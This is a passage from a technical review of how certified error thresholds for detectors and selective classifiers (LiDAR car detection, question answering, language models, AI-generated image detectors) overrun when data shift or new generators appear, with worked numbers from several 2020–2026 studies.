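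The promised error rate is the share of accepted detections in a frame that are wrong, averaged over all frames. A detection is wrong if it does not match a car that human annotators marked. Patel and Jung chose thresholds in one condition with Learn then Test at δ = 0.05, then used them unchanged in another. They moved thresholds between near and far distance, between clear weather and rain, and between the public datasets KITTI and nuScenes, each with its own trained detector.

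For each transfer, they computed a confidence interval for the error share in the new condition. They counted the limit as met if the whole interval was at or below it, as exceeded if the whole interval was above it, and as undecided otherwise. They had fixed the target limits at 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% in advance, with looser exploratory limits of 5% and 10%. They could not certify a threshold for the two strictest limits.

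With frames as the unit of observation, 168 of 240 outcomes were decided. At the 1% limit, only the transfer of the spatial threshold from nuScenes to KITTI failed on all five random splits of the data. At the 10% limit, moving thresholds into far distance and moving them into rain each failed for at least one score on at least four splits. The reverse moves were safe on all five.

Thresholds that still met the 1% limit after a transfer kept at most 29% of the correct detections. Thresholds chosen in the new condition itself kept a median of at most 33%, so the transfer was not the main reason for the low coverage. In one case, the threshold accepted almost nothing. A frame with no accepted detections counts as having no errors, so a threshold that accepts something in fewer than 1% of frames meets the 1% limit even if every accepted detection is wrong. Lost coverage is also more serious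 here than in a newsroom, where a person looks at the undecided pictures. Each rejected correct detection is a real car missing from the path planner's data. Patel and Jung therefore recommend a second target for missed objects.

Frames from one recording are not independent, because consecutive annotated frames in nuScenes are half a second apart and show the same objects from almost the same place. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings as the unit, only 5 of the 240 outcomes were decided. All five met the 10% limit, so this analysis did not establish any overruns.

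The zero-error formula from the first section explains why so few were decided. At the 1% limit, choosing a threshold takes at least 299 independent recordings and testing it takes another 368, with no errors in any of them. The nuScenes validation set has only 150 recordings. The frame-level results still show how a limit can be exceeded, but their stated error probabilities are not reliable.

### Four causes of an exceeded limit

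Patel and Jung identify four changes that can push a transferred threshold over its limit:

- The scores of correct and wrong detections overlap more.
- Wrong detections become more common, although the scores within each group stay the same.
- The scores of both groups move along the scale, so the same threshold accepts a different share of them.
- Wrong detections are spread differently over frames, for example concentrated in frames with few accepted detections, where each one counts for more.

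Researchers often summarise a detector's quality by its AUROC, which in this study is the chance that a random wrong detection has a higher uncertainty score than a random correct one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC reflects only the first of the four changes. The table shows what changed in four transfers where the frame-level test found that a limit was exceeded.

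| Transfer | Score | AUROC | Wrong share of all detections, before rejection | Other change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | spatial | 0.915 → 0.845 | 34% → 76% | none reported |
| Near to far, nuScenes | spatial | 0.729 → 0.655 | 19% → 51% | none reported |
| Clear to rain, nuScenes | existence | 0.844 → 0.856 | 33% → 42% | different spread of wrong detections over frames |
| nuScenes to KITTI | spatial | 0.749 → 0.905 | 35% → 55% | median score of correct detections fell from 0.23 to 0.12 |

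In rain, AUROC rose slightly, but the average wrong share per frame also rose, from 0.09 to 0.17, at the exploratory 10% limit. At the 1% limit, no weather transfer failed on all five splits.

Most of the increase occurred because a larger share of all detections was wrong in rain (42%) than in clear weather (33%). The threshold accepted nearly the same fractions of correct and of wrong detections in both kinds of weather, so the odds that an accepted detection was wrong had to rise by about the same factor as the odds among all detections. Those odds rose from 0.33/0.67 = 0.49 to 0.42/0.58 = 0.72, a factor of about 1.47. In clear weather, 12% of accepted detections were wrong, which is odds of 0.136. Multiplying by 1.47 gives odds of 0.20, or 17%, the share Patel and Jung measured in rain. The per-frame average rose more steeply because the wrong detections were also spread differently over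 the frames.

The rain data come from only 24 scenes, which also differ from the clear ones in location and traffic, so the study can't show that rain itself was the cause.

### Ranking failure and threshold failure

A detector can exceed its budget through a ranking failure, in which its scores no longer separate the two classes, so no threshold would work well. In a threshold failure, the scores still separate the classes, but the threshold carried over from calibration is in the wrong place.

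At greater distances, ranking partly failed, and AUROC fell by about 0.07 on both datasets. Moving from nuScenes to KITTI mainly caused a threshold failure. The spatial score separated correct from wrong detections better on KITTI, but its values were lower there, so the old threshold accepted about 25% of wrong detections, compared with 8% on nuScenes. Choosing a new threshold on KITTI would correct for the lower values.

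Rain was also a threshold failure. A stricter threshold would reduce the share of accepted detections that are wrong, but it would reject more correct detections here because there are more wrong ones to keep out.

A detector can have a perfect AUROC and still fail at its threshold. Suppose the newsroom's detector gives genuine pictures scores between 0.1 and 0.3 and known fakes scores between 0.6 and 0.9, with the threshold at 0.45. A new generator's fakes all score 0.4. Every fake still scores higher than every genuine picture, so AUROC is 1, but the new fakes all fall below the threshold and the detector labels them "genuine". *SIFT* (2026), which concerns checks on the written reasoning of language models, states formally that AUROC depends on how pairs of scores are ordered, which does not determine where the scores lie relative to a fixed threshold.

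AUROC and the detection rate at a fixed threshold can differ widely in practice. *RankShift* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.983 for a method for detecting anomalies in computer logs, but at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%, the method detected only 21.3% of the anomalies. An overly strict threshold may be the reason. If it had flagged 5% of the normal records, a detection rate of 21.3% would have capped AUROC at 0.961, below the reported 0.983. So if both figures describe comparable data, the threshold must have flagged less than 5% of the normal records. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) also separates the two measures for detectors of jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a chatbot out of its rules, because a high AUROC can accompany a low detection rate for one family of attacks.

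*SHIFT-JEV* comes close to isolating the threshold's role by applying the same certification procedure to two confidence scores that ranked the smaller language model's errors about equally well (AUROC 0.75 to 0.76). With the model's top probability as the score, risk exceeded a 10% budget in 15 of 27 tests and averaged 16.0%. With a learned score, risk exceeded the budget in 5 tests and averaged 6.4%. The tests reuse the same items, so the counts are only descriptive.

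A plausible reason is that a top probability of 0.6, for example, means something different with 77 options than with two, so one threshold cannot suit both. The learned score also used the number of options and the top option's lead over the next.

Pooling also hides ranking failures. For a fixed set of genuine pictures, the overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for each generator, weighted by its share of the fakes. If a detector has an AUROC of 0.95 on the old generators but 0.50, no better than guessing, on a new one that makes up a tenth of the fakes, the overall AUROC is still 0.905.

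### The accuracy–coverage curve under shift

Researchers plot the accuracy of a classifier's answers at every level of coverage to see how well it orders them. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare this curve with that of an ideal classifier that has the same overall accuracy A but answers all the inputs it gets right before any it gets wrong. The ideal classifier makes no mistakes until coverage reaches A, and after that its accuracy at coverage c is A/c. Rabanser and Papernot call the distance between the two curves the selective-classification gap.

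If a classifier is right on 80% of all inputs, its ideal accuracy is 100% at 80% coverage and 88.9% at 90% coverage. If its actual accuracy at 80% coverage is 92%, the gap is 8 percentage points. As long as coverage is no higher than the classifier's accuracy on all inputs, the ideal accuracy is 100%, so the gap equals the selective risk.

Rabanser and Papernot measured the gap under three kinds of shift. They sheared, rotated and moved a simple two-dimensional dataset, corrupted small photographs with increasingly severe noise, blur and weather effects, and tested a cancer detector on tissue images from a different hospital. As the shifts grew stronger, the curve fell further below the ideal one. The curves are compared at the same coverage, so abstaining on a fixed share of inputs removed fewer of the errors than it should have. The gap may have widened partly because overall accuracy fell,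 since a classifier that makes more errors can rank more of them badly. These shifts changed the appearance of inputs with familiar labels, so they do not show how large the gap would be for a new label.

Rescaling the scores without changing their order does not close the gap, because the classifier still answers the same inputs at each level of coverage. It can repair a threshold failure, because shifting all the scores relative to a fixed threshold has the same effect as moving the threshold. Improving the ranking requires a score that orders the inputs differently. In Rabanser and Papernot's experiments without shift, averaging five separately trained networks narrowed the gap most.

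Like AUROC, the risk-coverage curve does not show threshold failures. Each point on the curve uses whatever threshold gives that coverage on the test data, but a deployed detector keeps the threshold set during calibration. After a shift, that threshold may correspond to a different point on the curve, with different coverage and higher risk than the operator chose.

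## How large were the overruns when whole groups were held out?

To calculate the new selective risk with the last section's formulas, an operator must know how often the detector answers a new category and how often those answers are wrong. Nobody knows either number in advance, but researchers can imitate the arrival of a new category by setting the threshold on some groups of labelled data and testing it on the others. Zhou and Wang did this with synthetic scores, recordings of machines and AI-generated images. They also split the same data at random, so that every group appeared in both the calibration and test data. Both designs use the same detector and bounds, so a difference in the results is probably due to the missing groups.

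They compared uncertified thresholds with thresholds certified by the Hoeffding, Clopper–Pearson or betting bound. The failure probability δ was always 0.1, so certified thresholds may overrun in up to 10% of runs even when the test and calibration data come from the same distribution. A run counted as an overrun if the detector answered at least one test input and more than a share α of its answers were wrong. This measures how often the error rate exceeded α, but not by how much.

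### Overruns without any new group

The first synthetic test had no groups. Each run drew 200 calibration points and 5,000 test points from one population, in which 10%, 30% or 50% of inputs were harmful. The scores separated the two classes fairly well, with an AUROC of about 0.86. At a budget of 5%, the uncertified thresholds overran in 49%, 73% and 70% of runs, respectively. They never overran at a budget of 20% with 10% harmful inputs, because even a detector that accepts everything would be wrong only 10% of the time.

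The certified thresholds never overran in 2,700 runs of this test. On random splits of the other data, they overran in 2 of 900 runs with synthetic groups and 2 of 3,000 with real scores. These totals are low partly because a detector that answers nothing cannot overrun. Hoeffding certified nothing in eight of the nine synthetic settings, and Clopper–Pearson certified nothing in four and almost nothing in a fifth. Runs in which the detector answered a good share of inputs are more informative. With Clopper–Pearson, it answered 55% at a 10% budget with 10% harmful inputs, and 48% at a 20% budget with 30% harmful inputs, without an overrun in either setting.

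Uncertified thresholds did no better on real scores. They overran in 34% to 52% of random splits of the images and 20% to 68% of random splits of the machine sounds. So a user can't blame an overrun on a new category without first checking how often the threshold overran on the old ones.

Randomly splitting frames can also make a detector look better than it is, because near-identical frames from the same recording end up on both sides of the split. Patel and Jung tested thresholds on nuScenes in the same distance or weather condition in which they had chosen them. With a random split, none of 112 outcomes exceeded its limit. When they kept all frames of a recording on the same side, 5 of 113 did, which is still within the 7.5% their method allows.

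### Overruns with unseen groups

For the main synthetic comparison, Zhou and Wang made six groups that differed in the share of harmful inputs (5% to 45%), how well the scores separated the classes, and where the scores lay on the scale. In grouped splits, they calibrated thresholds on three groups and tested them on the other three. The table gives the share of runs, for these groups and for the real scores, in which thresholds certified with Clopper–Pearson overran.

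| Scores | Budget α | Random splits | Grouped splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic groups | 5% | 0% | 11% |
| Synthetic groups | 10% | 0% | 27% |
| Synthetic groups | 20% | 1% | 30% |
| AI-generated images | 10% | 0% | 2% |
| AI-generated images | 20% | 0% | 6% |
| Machine sounds | 40% | 0–2% | 18–26% on three of four score types |

Coverage on the synthetic groups barely changed at a 10% budget. Results for the betting bound were similar, with overruns in 16% of runs and coverage of 0.53 instead of 0.56. Uncertified thresholds overran in 49% of runs with or without new groups.

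The exact 95% interval around the 27% in the table is 19% to 37%, well above the 10% that δ allows. This interval applies only to these six groups. There are only 20 ways to choose three groups out of six, so the 100 runs repeat each choice about five times on average. A different set of six could have given a very different rate.

The image data consisted of 800 real pictures and 100 fakes from each of seven generators. The detector, trained separately and never changed, had an AUROC of 0.835. Each grouped split used real pictures and fakes from four generators for calibration, then real pictures and fakes from the other three for testing. The overrun rates of 2% and 6% are below δ, so they do not show that the certificates failed. The range of 9% to 30% that the paper's abstract gives for unseen machine types or generators comes from the synthetic groups.

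The grouped image splits may not have been worse than the random ones. Three of the 50 grouped runs (6%) were overruns, compared with none of the 50 random runs. If the kind of split made no difference, all three overruns would fall on the grouped side about 12% of the time. But the exact 95% interval for the grouped rate is 1% to 17%, so the true rate could also be above δ.

The mixture of pictures may also have helped the detector, because calibration had 400 fakes and the test had 300. If the real pictures were split evenly, a threshold with a selective risk of exactly 20% in calibration would have had a risk of 15.8% in the test with equally difficult fakes. Fakes from the new generators would have had to be noticeably harder to detect than the old ones to cause an overrun.

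The machine sounds gave the highest overrun rates on real data, but the detectors were very weak, with AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.65 across the four score types. The data cover seven machine types, with 200 clips of each, half normal and half anomalous. With certified thresholds on random splits, the detectors abstained on almost every clip at error budgets of 20% or less, so the comparison uses a budget of 40%. Few operators would want such a loose limit, since passing every clip as normal would be wrong 50% of the time.

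Even at 40%, the Clopper–Pearson threshold for one score type allowed answers on only 0.6% of clips on average under random splits, or about four of 700. The zero-error formula requires at least 18 accepted calibration clips, so most of those runs must have produced no answers.

Samples this small also make the overrun count noisy. A detector with a true selective risk of 30% that answers 18 test clips has about a 14% chance of getting more than 40% of them wrong. Some of the overruns on machine sounds may therefore be due to chance, but chance would not explain why nearly all of them involved the same type of machine.

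### The hardest groups

That type was the valve. The detector barely beat guessing on valves, with an AUROC of 0.545 for the score type that Zhou and Wang examined. Certified thresholds overran in 63% of the grouped runs with valves in the test set and in none of the others. If each run held out three of the seven types, as with the generators, 3/7 of runs would include valves in the test set, and the overall overrun rate would be 27%, close to the top of the reported range.

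Holding out a hard group makes the calibration data easier, so the procedure can certify a more permissive threshold, or certify one where it would otherwise have abstained on everything. It also makes the test data harder, because the held-out group is concentrated there. A pooled certificate limits only the average error rate over the calibration groups, not the rate in each group, so easy groups can offset a hard one.

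The image results follow the same pattern. The detector's AUROC was 0.980 for the generator GLIDE and 0.690 for VQDM, measured against the same real pictures. At a threshold certified on all generators for a 20% budget, fakes made up 0% to 2% of accepted pictures for the two easiest generators and 23% to 30% for Midjourney and VQDM. Zhou and Wang also ran 100 grouped splits and counted how many of the three generators they call hardest (VQDM, ADM and Stable Diffusion 1.5) were in the test set. Drawing three of seven generators at random gives 35 equally likely combinations.

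| Hardest generators in the test set | Combinations | Runs that overran | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None or one | 22 of 35 | 0% | 0% |
| Two | 12 of 35 | 21% | 7.2% |
| All three | 1 of 35 | 100% | 2.9% |

The contributions add up to 10.1%. This is higher than the 6% found in the 50 runs of the main comparison, but the two are compatible, because with a true rate of 10%, 50 runs would produce three or fewer overruns about a quarter of the time. The 10.1% is also almost equal to δ, so on average over random choices of generators, the image certificates overran at about the permitted rate.

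That average doesn't describe what an individual operator faces, because the result here depended mostly on which generators were missing. The failure probability δ accounts only for chance in drawing the calibration data. For a newsroom whose spring pictures include none from the three hard generators, the relevant figure is in the bottom row.

The "100%" in the bottom row probably means three overruns out of three, since a combination with a probability of 1 in 35 should appear about three times in 100 splits. The choice of the three hardest generators also depends on the measure, as Midjourney was among the two worst by the share of fakes accepted but isn't on the list. The general pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages, because about 34 runs should have had two of the hard generators and about 63 at most one.

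AI music generators also differ widely in how hard they are to detect when left out of training. *Echoes* (2026) describes a test with 12 sources of AI-generated music, in which a detector was trained on 11 and tested on the twelfth. Leaving a source out raised the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false positives and misses are equally common, by 2 to 3 percentage points for Suno, Brev and DiffRhythm, but by 10 to 11 for Mubert, Stable Audio, AudioLDM and MusicGen. Because the equal error rate uses a threshold that suits the test data, these results are evidence about how well the detector ranks tracks. The detector also never trained on the missing source, whereas Zhou and Wang changed only the data used to set the threshold.

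### Using the strictest group threshold

To keep easy groups from hiding a hard one, Zhou and Wang certified a threshold for each calibration group separately, dividing δ by the number of groups, and deployed the strictest. On the synthetic groups, overruns fell from 11–30% to 0–7% with Clopper–Pearson and from 9–29% to 0–3% with the betting bound. On the images, the certified thresholds no longer overran.

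The detector then answered far fewer inputs. With Clopper–Pearson on the synthetic groups, coverage fell from 0.62 to 0.02 at a 10% budget and from 0.90 to 0.28 at a 20% budget. On the images, it fell from 0.70 to 0.03 at a 40% budget.

Part of the loss comes from the size of the groups. Each synthetic group had 200 calibration points, and δ had to cover three groups and 200 candidate thresholds. Under the zero-error formula, each group then needs 39 accepted points without a mistake at a 20% budget, and 83 at a 10% budget. In a group where up to 45% of inputs are harmful, the 83 least suspicious ones will rarely all be benign. A larger sample from each group would make this requirement easier to meet, but the hardest group would still determine the threshold for all the others.

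The rule has no guarantee for a new group, which may be harder than any in calibration. Its success at a 10% budget is also hard to interpret, because a detector that answers 2% of inputs has few chances to make errors. Comparing it with a pooled threshold tightened to the same coverage would show whether using the groups helps or whether the rule succeeds only because it answers so few inputs.

Uncertified thresholds allow a partial test of this. Using the strictest uncertified group threshold at a 10% budget lowered overruns from 49% to 22%, with coverage at 0.61. Considering the groups separately therefore helped even without a bound, but overruns still exceeded 10%.

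All of these experiments use losses that count each output as either right or wrong, so they do not show how often certificates would fail for graded losses, such as the share of form fields that a program extracts incorrectly. They also do not show how large the overruns were, but several studies of language models report error rates that do.

### Question answering on unfamiliar datasets

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, tested a system that finds the answer to a question in a passage of text and may abstain. They trained BERT, an early language model, on the SQuAD dataset. Half of the test questions came from SQuAD and half from one of five other datasets, such as TriviaQA or NewsQA. Under the simplest rule, the system abstains when the model's probability for its best answer is too low.

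On average, the model was less confident about the unfamiliar questions, but it was still overconfident about them. At a stated probability of 0.6, about 80% of its answers to SQuAD questions were correct, compared with 45% of its answers to the unfamiliar ones.

Their accuracy figures allow a simple estimate of an overrun. Without abstaining, the model answered 81% of SQuAD questions correctly, but only 18% to 48% of questions in the other datasets, or 39% on average. An operator who checked it only on SQuAD and promised 80% accuracy would have no reason to abstain. On the mixed test set, answering every question would give about 60% accuracy. Selective risk would be about 40% at 100% coverage, twice the 20% budget.

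Kamath and colleagues used the test data to find the coverage at which 80% of the answers were correct, rather than carrying a threshold over in this way, so their results measure ranking. The best possible ordering of the questions would have allowed 74.9% coverage, but ranking them by the model's own probabilities allowed only 48.2%.

A second, much simpler model improved the ranking by predicting whether an answer was correct from the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the question-answering model's five highest probabilities. Training this second model on SQuAD alone raised coverage to 53.7%. Adding examples from a third dataset, different from the unfamiliar one in the test, raised coverage to 56.1%. Using those extra examples to train the question-answering model itself gave only 51.8%.

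The extra examples helped most when the two outside datasets were alike. TriviaQA and SearchQA both use snippets from the web, and examples from each helped with the other. Examples from other datasets didn't help much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. To prepare for new categories this way, an operator has to guess roughly what they will be like.

The second model had almost no advantage when all the test questions came from one source. Confidence still separated better answers from worse ones within each dataset, but when the datasets were mixed, the same confidence corresponded to two different accuracies. Abstaining on every unfamiliar question would not have been a good solution either, because the model answered many of them correctly.

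Kamath and colleagues read 100 of the second model's most confident errors on TriviaQA and found that 62% were valid alternative answers or differed only slightly in where the answer began or ended. For HotpotQA the figure was 34%. Strict scoring can therefore make selective risk on a new dataset look higher than it is.

### When the new data are too hard for any threshold

The 74.9% limit on coverage in that experiment follows from the ideal classifier of the last section. If a classifier would be wrong on a share μ of all inputs when it always answered, its accuracy at coverage C can be at most (1 − μ)/C. Keeping selective risk at or below α requires an accuracy of at least 1 − α, and therefore

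1 − C ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

For the mixed questions, μ is about 0.40 and α is 0.20, so the system must abstain on at least a quarter of them. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, uses this limit to explain why thresholds calibrated on one dataset and used on another missed a 10% risk target in 14 of 16 transfers. The tasks were finding names in text and answering factual questions.

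Every new dataset had an error rate between 40% and 84% before abstention. To meet the target, the system has to abstain on at least a third of inputs if its error rate is 40%, and on at least 82% if it is 84%. The two thresholds that met the target abstained on nearly everything. Kotte also reports that tasks like these could almost never be certified at a 10% budget on their own data. The 14 failures are therefore poor evidence about what happens to a certificate that was useful before the change.

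### Harder and easier data

A detector can exceed its error budget even when calibration included every group, if the hard groups become more common. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, sorted multiple-choice science questions into easy, medium and hard. They calibrated thresholds for three language models on equal shares of each, then tested them on a mixture in which half the questions were hard. The three models exceeded a 10% budget in 47%, 32% and 15% of trials.

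The average selective risk in the worst of these cases was only 9.9%, up from 7.0% without the change. A rise of about three percentage points can therefore bring the overrun rate near one half if the threshold was already close to the limit. The grouping itself contributed to the overruns, because Salem and colleagues had defined difficulty by the same confidence score that the threshold used. When they defined it by another model's score, the three overrun rates were between 31% and 39%.

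The control in Salem and colleagues' study is less clean than Zhou and Wang's. With δ set to 0.05, the thresholds overran in 9% to 11% of trials even when the mixture did not change. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration set, but the search is a more likely cause, because they tested 100 candidate thresholds at the full δ and kept the most permissive one that passed. Halving δ lowered one model's rate from 11% to 5.4%.

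Moving from hard data to easier data reduces coverage instead. Salem and colleagues calibrated a threshold for one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, on a harder set of questions and applied it to the science questions. The model answered 28.8% of them, compared with 69.5% when the threshold was calibrated on the science questions. With transferred thresholds, the other two models answered none.

*Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry for a method that certifies the opening steps of a language model's written reasoning. With a 5% target, a rule fitted on arithmetic problems had a 14.8% error rate on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, while a rule fitted on GSM8K had a 5.1% error rate on arithmetic. Patel and Jung's LiDAR results show a similar pattern. With one exception, limits were exceeded only in conditions where a larger share of all detections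 was wrong.

Coverage and selective risk can also worsen together. When Salem and colleagues changed the prompt for the same science questions to ask for step-by-step reasoning, the old threshold let through answers to 67% of the questions instead of 87%, and 20.3% of those answers were wrong, twice the allowed rate. Recalibrating the threshold for the new prompt lowered the risk to 6.7% but reduced coverage to 36%.

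Some thresholds still control risk on data from outside the calibration set. In *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (2026), thresholds calibrated on one collection of programming problems, MBPP, controlled risk about as well on another, HumanEval. Both consist mostly of short Python exercises, so a threshold that works on one may well work on the other.

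## What happens to detectors of AI-generated images and text when a new generator appears?

Zhou and Wang's image experiments held out generators such as ADM, GLIDE and VQDM, which date from 2021 and 2022. Other researchers have since tested detectors on generators released as late as 2026. Most report false-positive and detection rates instead of selective risk, and a new generator affects these two rates very differently.

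A detector's false-positive rate depends only on genuine pictures. If a newsroom promises to flag at most 5% of them, it keeps that promise as long as the kind of genuine pictures it receives doesn't change, even if its detector misses every fake from a new generator. The newsroom may not notice the missed fakes, because complaints come from photographers whose work the detector flagged.

### Five detectors of AI art

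In *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift*, Thakur, Li and Stamp (2026) measured how large this effect can be. They trained five detectors to separate human artworks from pictures made by two older generators, Latent Diffusion and Stable Diffusion 2.1. Each detector is a pretrained image network, left unchanged, followed by a single linear layer that produces the score. They set each threshold on 15,000 other pictures from the same sources, choosing the value with the highest balanced accuracy, which is the average of the detection rate and the share of human artworks not flagged.

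They then kept the thresholds and tested the detectors on 10,000 pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a newer generator with a different architecture. To keep subjects and styles comparable, they took 10,000 human artworks that were not in the training data, used software to describe each one, and had the generator make a picture from each description. The same artworks were the human half of the new test.

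| Detector's network | False-positive rate, old test → new test | Detection rate, old generators → new generator | AUROC, old test → new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.3% → 0.2% | 99.7% → 56.8% | 1.00 → 0.97 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 2.7% → 2.7% | 97.3% → 55.6% | 1.00 → 0.93 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 4.4% → 4.3% | 94.8% → 47.5% | 0.99 → 0.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 3.5% → 3.7% | 96.2% → 46.2% | 0.99 → 0.88 |
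| ResNet-18 | 7.7% → 8.2% | 92.9% → 41.9% | 0.98 → 0.80 |

False-positive rates all changed by less than half a percentage point, while detection rates fell by 42 to 51 points. An operator who had promised a limit on selective risk would have far exceeded it. If half the pictures were made by humans and half by the old generators, about 0.3% of the pictures that the CLIP detector passed as human would have been generated. If the new generator had made the generated half, the figure would have been 30%.

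The detection rate for the new generator's pictures varied by style, so an operator who tested only one style could badly misjudge the detector. Averaged over the five detectors, the rate was 34% for Realism and 76% for Ukiyo-e, the Japanese woodblock style with flat colours and bold outlines.

### REALIS: 42 generators and one fixed threshold

One new generator is a small sample of the generators a detector may face. *REALIS* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) assembles 1.43 million images, including the output of 42 text-to-image generators. Each generated image comes from a prompt describing a particular real image, which makes it harder for a detector to succeed by recognising subject matter. A real image and its generated counterparts always stay in the same part of the data.

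They assigned the generators to four splits by architecture and image quality, so that detection becomes harder from training to validation, test and "Expert". Five of the 19 training generators also appear in the validation and test splits. The Expert split has 16 generators, nine of them proprietary, and none of the 16 appears in training. The table gives averages over detectors that Gushchin and colleagues fine-tuned on the training split. The detectors flagged an image if its score exceeded 0.5.

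| Split | Generators | Of these, also in training | Mean AUROC | Mean detection rate | Mean false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 10 | 5 | 0.87 | 72.1% | 16% |
| Test | 10 | 5 | 0.86 | 69.3% | 16% |
| Expert | 16 | 0 | about 0.75 | 44.7% | 16% |

Here too, the false-positive rate stayed level while detection fell. But the threshold of 0.5 was a default that nobody had adjusted to meet a target error rate, and false-positive rates varied widely around the 16% average. Three detectors (DMID, AIDE and LASTED) flagged less than 1% of real images, while MaskSim flagged 41% to 43% and EFFORT 52% to 59%. A newsroom using the default threshold could therefore miss most fakes or wrongly flag more than half of its real photos, depending on the detector.

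New generators account for only part of the fall from 72.1% to 44.7%, because Gushchin and colleagues also chose harder images for the Expert split. They kept images only where real and generated ones with similar content and quality were about equally common. Of the remaining generated images, they kept only those that a vision-language model rated highly.

For detectors that were not fine-tuned in the study, keeping the regions where the two classes mix lowered the average AUROC from 0.826 to 0.809. Keeping only the hardest generators then lowered it to 0.723, and the quality filter finally lowered it to 0.716. The choice of generators therefore accounts for most of the decline, at least when the steps come in this order. However, these generators were chosen for being hard, and hard generators are not necessarily new.

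The validation and test splits allow a more direct check because they mix generators from the training data with unfamiliar ones. The average AUROC was 0.864 for familiar and 0.870 for unfamiliar generators in the validation split, and 0.865 and 0.853 in the test split. A detector trained on 19 generators therefore seems to perform about as well on some new generators as on familiar ones. But the comparison is imperfect because four of the five familiar generators date from 2025, while most of the unfamiliar ones are older and may be easier to detect.

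Within the Expert split, average AUROC ranged from 0.86 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large-Turbo to 0.64 for Kandinsky 5. The result depends heavily on which generator is missing, as in Zhou and Wang's grouped splits.

The false-positive rate stays steady only if the genuine images don't change. When Gushchin and colleagues compressed, blurred or otherwise processed the Expert images, the conventional detectors generally produced more false positives and more misses. In the newsroom, the new phone from the earlier example would similarly change the genuine images.

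### Thresholds set from real images only

If the false-positive rate depends only on real images, an operator can set the threshold without any fakes. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* with SaySee, a detector they did not train on generated images. SaySee uses a vision-language model, which represents images and sentences as points in the same space. It takes the direction in that space between descriptions of real images and descriptions of AI-generated ones, and scores each image by its position along that direction. It then subtracts the shifts that compression, image type and subject cause in the scores of real images.

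SaySee's standard threshold is the value with the highest balanced accuracy on 5,000 real and 5,000 generated images. As an alternative that uses only real images, Xu and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores in a reference set, so that 5% of those images score above it. They tried three reference sets and measured the results on 24 evaluation sets.

| Threshold from | False-positive rate, standard benchmarks | False-positive rate, images from the web and social media | False-positive rate, all sets | Detection rate, all sets |
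|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real and generated images | 0.2% | 2.5% | 1.5% | 88.9% |
| Real images of many kinds | 1.2% | 18.6% | 9.9% | 93.9% |
| Real photographs only | 0.8% | 13.5% | 7.2% | 93.1% |
| Many kinds plus social-media photographs | 0.5% | 7.6% | 4.1% | 91.3% |

The choice of threshold mattered most on MLLMGenSet, a set of pictures from two recent generators, GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2. The standard threshold caught only 17.8% of them and flagged 0.3% of the real images, far below the 5% false-positive limit. The three thresholds from real images caught 25.6% to 39.0% and flagged 0.8% to 1.9%. Allowing slightly more false positives therefore roughly doubled the detection rate at best, which still left 61% of the fakes undetected.

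SaySee's misses on MLLMGenSet were probably caused mainly by the combination of content and processing, rather than by the generators themselves. On another evaluation set, SaySee missed at most 4% of the pictures from GPT Image 2. MLLMGenSet consists mostly of text-heavy layouts, and its creators had processed and upscaled half of the generated images. SaySee missed 92% of the processed half and 72% of the original files. An operator could not have foreseen this from a list of the generators in the calibration data.

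The higher detection rate came with many false alarms. A lower threshold always flags at least as many pictures, so the 39.0% must belong to the lowest of the three thresholds, which was set using real images of many kinds. That threshold flagged 18.6% of real images from the web and social media, nearly four times the intended 5%, even though no new generator was involved. Adding social-media photographs to the reference set reduced the rate to 7.6%, still above the target.

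Setting the threshold from real images does not always catch more fakes. With a second vision-language model, this method gave higher thresholds than the standard one. The false-positive rate across all sets fell from 8.1% to between 4.1% and 7.6%, and the detection rate fell from 90.6% to between 84.4% and 90.2%.

### A misplaced threshold

When a detector misses many new fakes but flags few genuine pictures, the only problem may be its threshold. Yang, Goenawan and colleagues argue in *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (2026) that this is common. In their account, detectors learn superficial traces of the generators in their training data. New fakes lack those traces, so their scores shift together towards those of genuine pictures.

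The remedy is to move the threshold by a single number, α, and leave the rest of the detector unchanged. The score here is a logit, the logarithm of the estimated odds that the picture is fake, and the usual threshold is 0. If genuine pictures keep their old distribution, the correct logit for a picture x after a new generator appears is

old logit + log[p_new(x | fake) / p_old(x | fake)] + a constant for the changed share of fakes

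Yang and colleagues assume that the middle term is about the same for all new fakes. The whole correction is then a constant, so moving the threshold is enough.

Taken exactly, this assumption is very strong. If the ratio is the same for every new fake, the new fakes must come from some part of the old fakes' range, in the same relative proportions as before. For a picture that no old generator could have produced, the ratio's denominator is zero, which is the same problem that prevents reweighting. The derivation is therefore best read as motivation for the method, and the support for the method comes from its results.

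The correction needs data from the new population. By default, Yang and colleagues draw 100 images from the test data, about 1% of it, and they report good results with as few as 10. If the images have labels, the method fits one smooth curve to the scores of the genuine images and another to those of the fakes, then picks the α that minimises the sum of the false-positive rate and the miss rate. Without labels, it looks for the point around which all the scores balance:

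∫ (z − α) p(z) dz = 0

Here z is the score and p(z) is its density. The solution of this equation is the average score, although the full method also gives less weight to uncertain scores.

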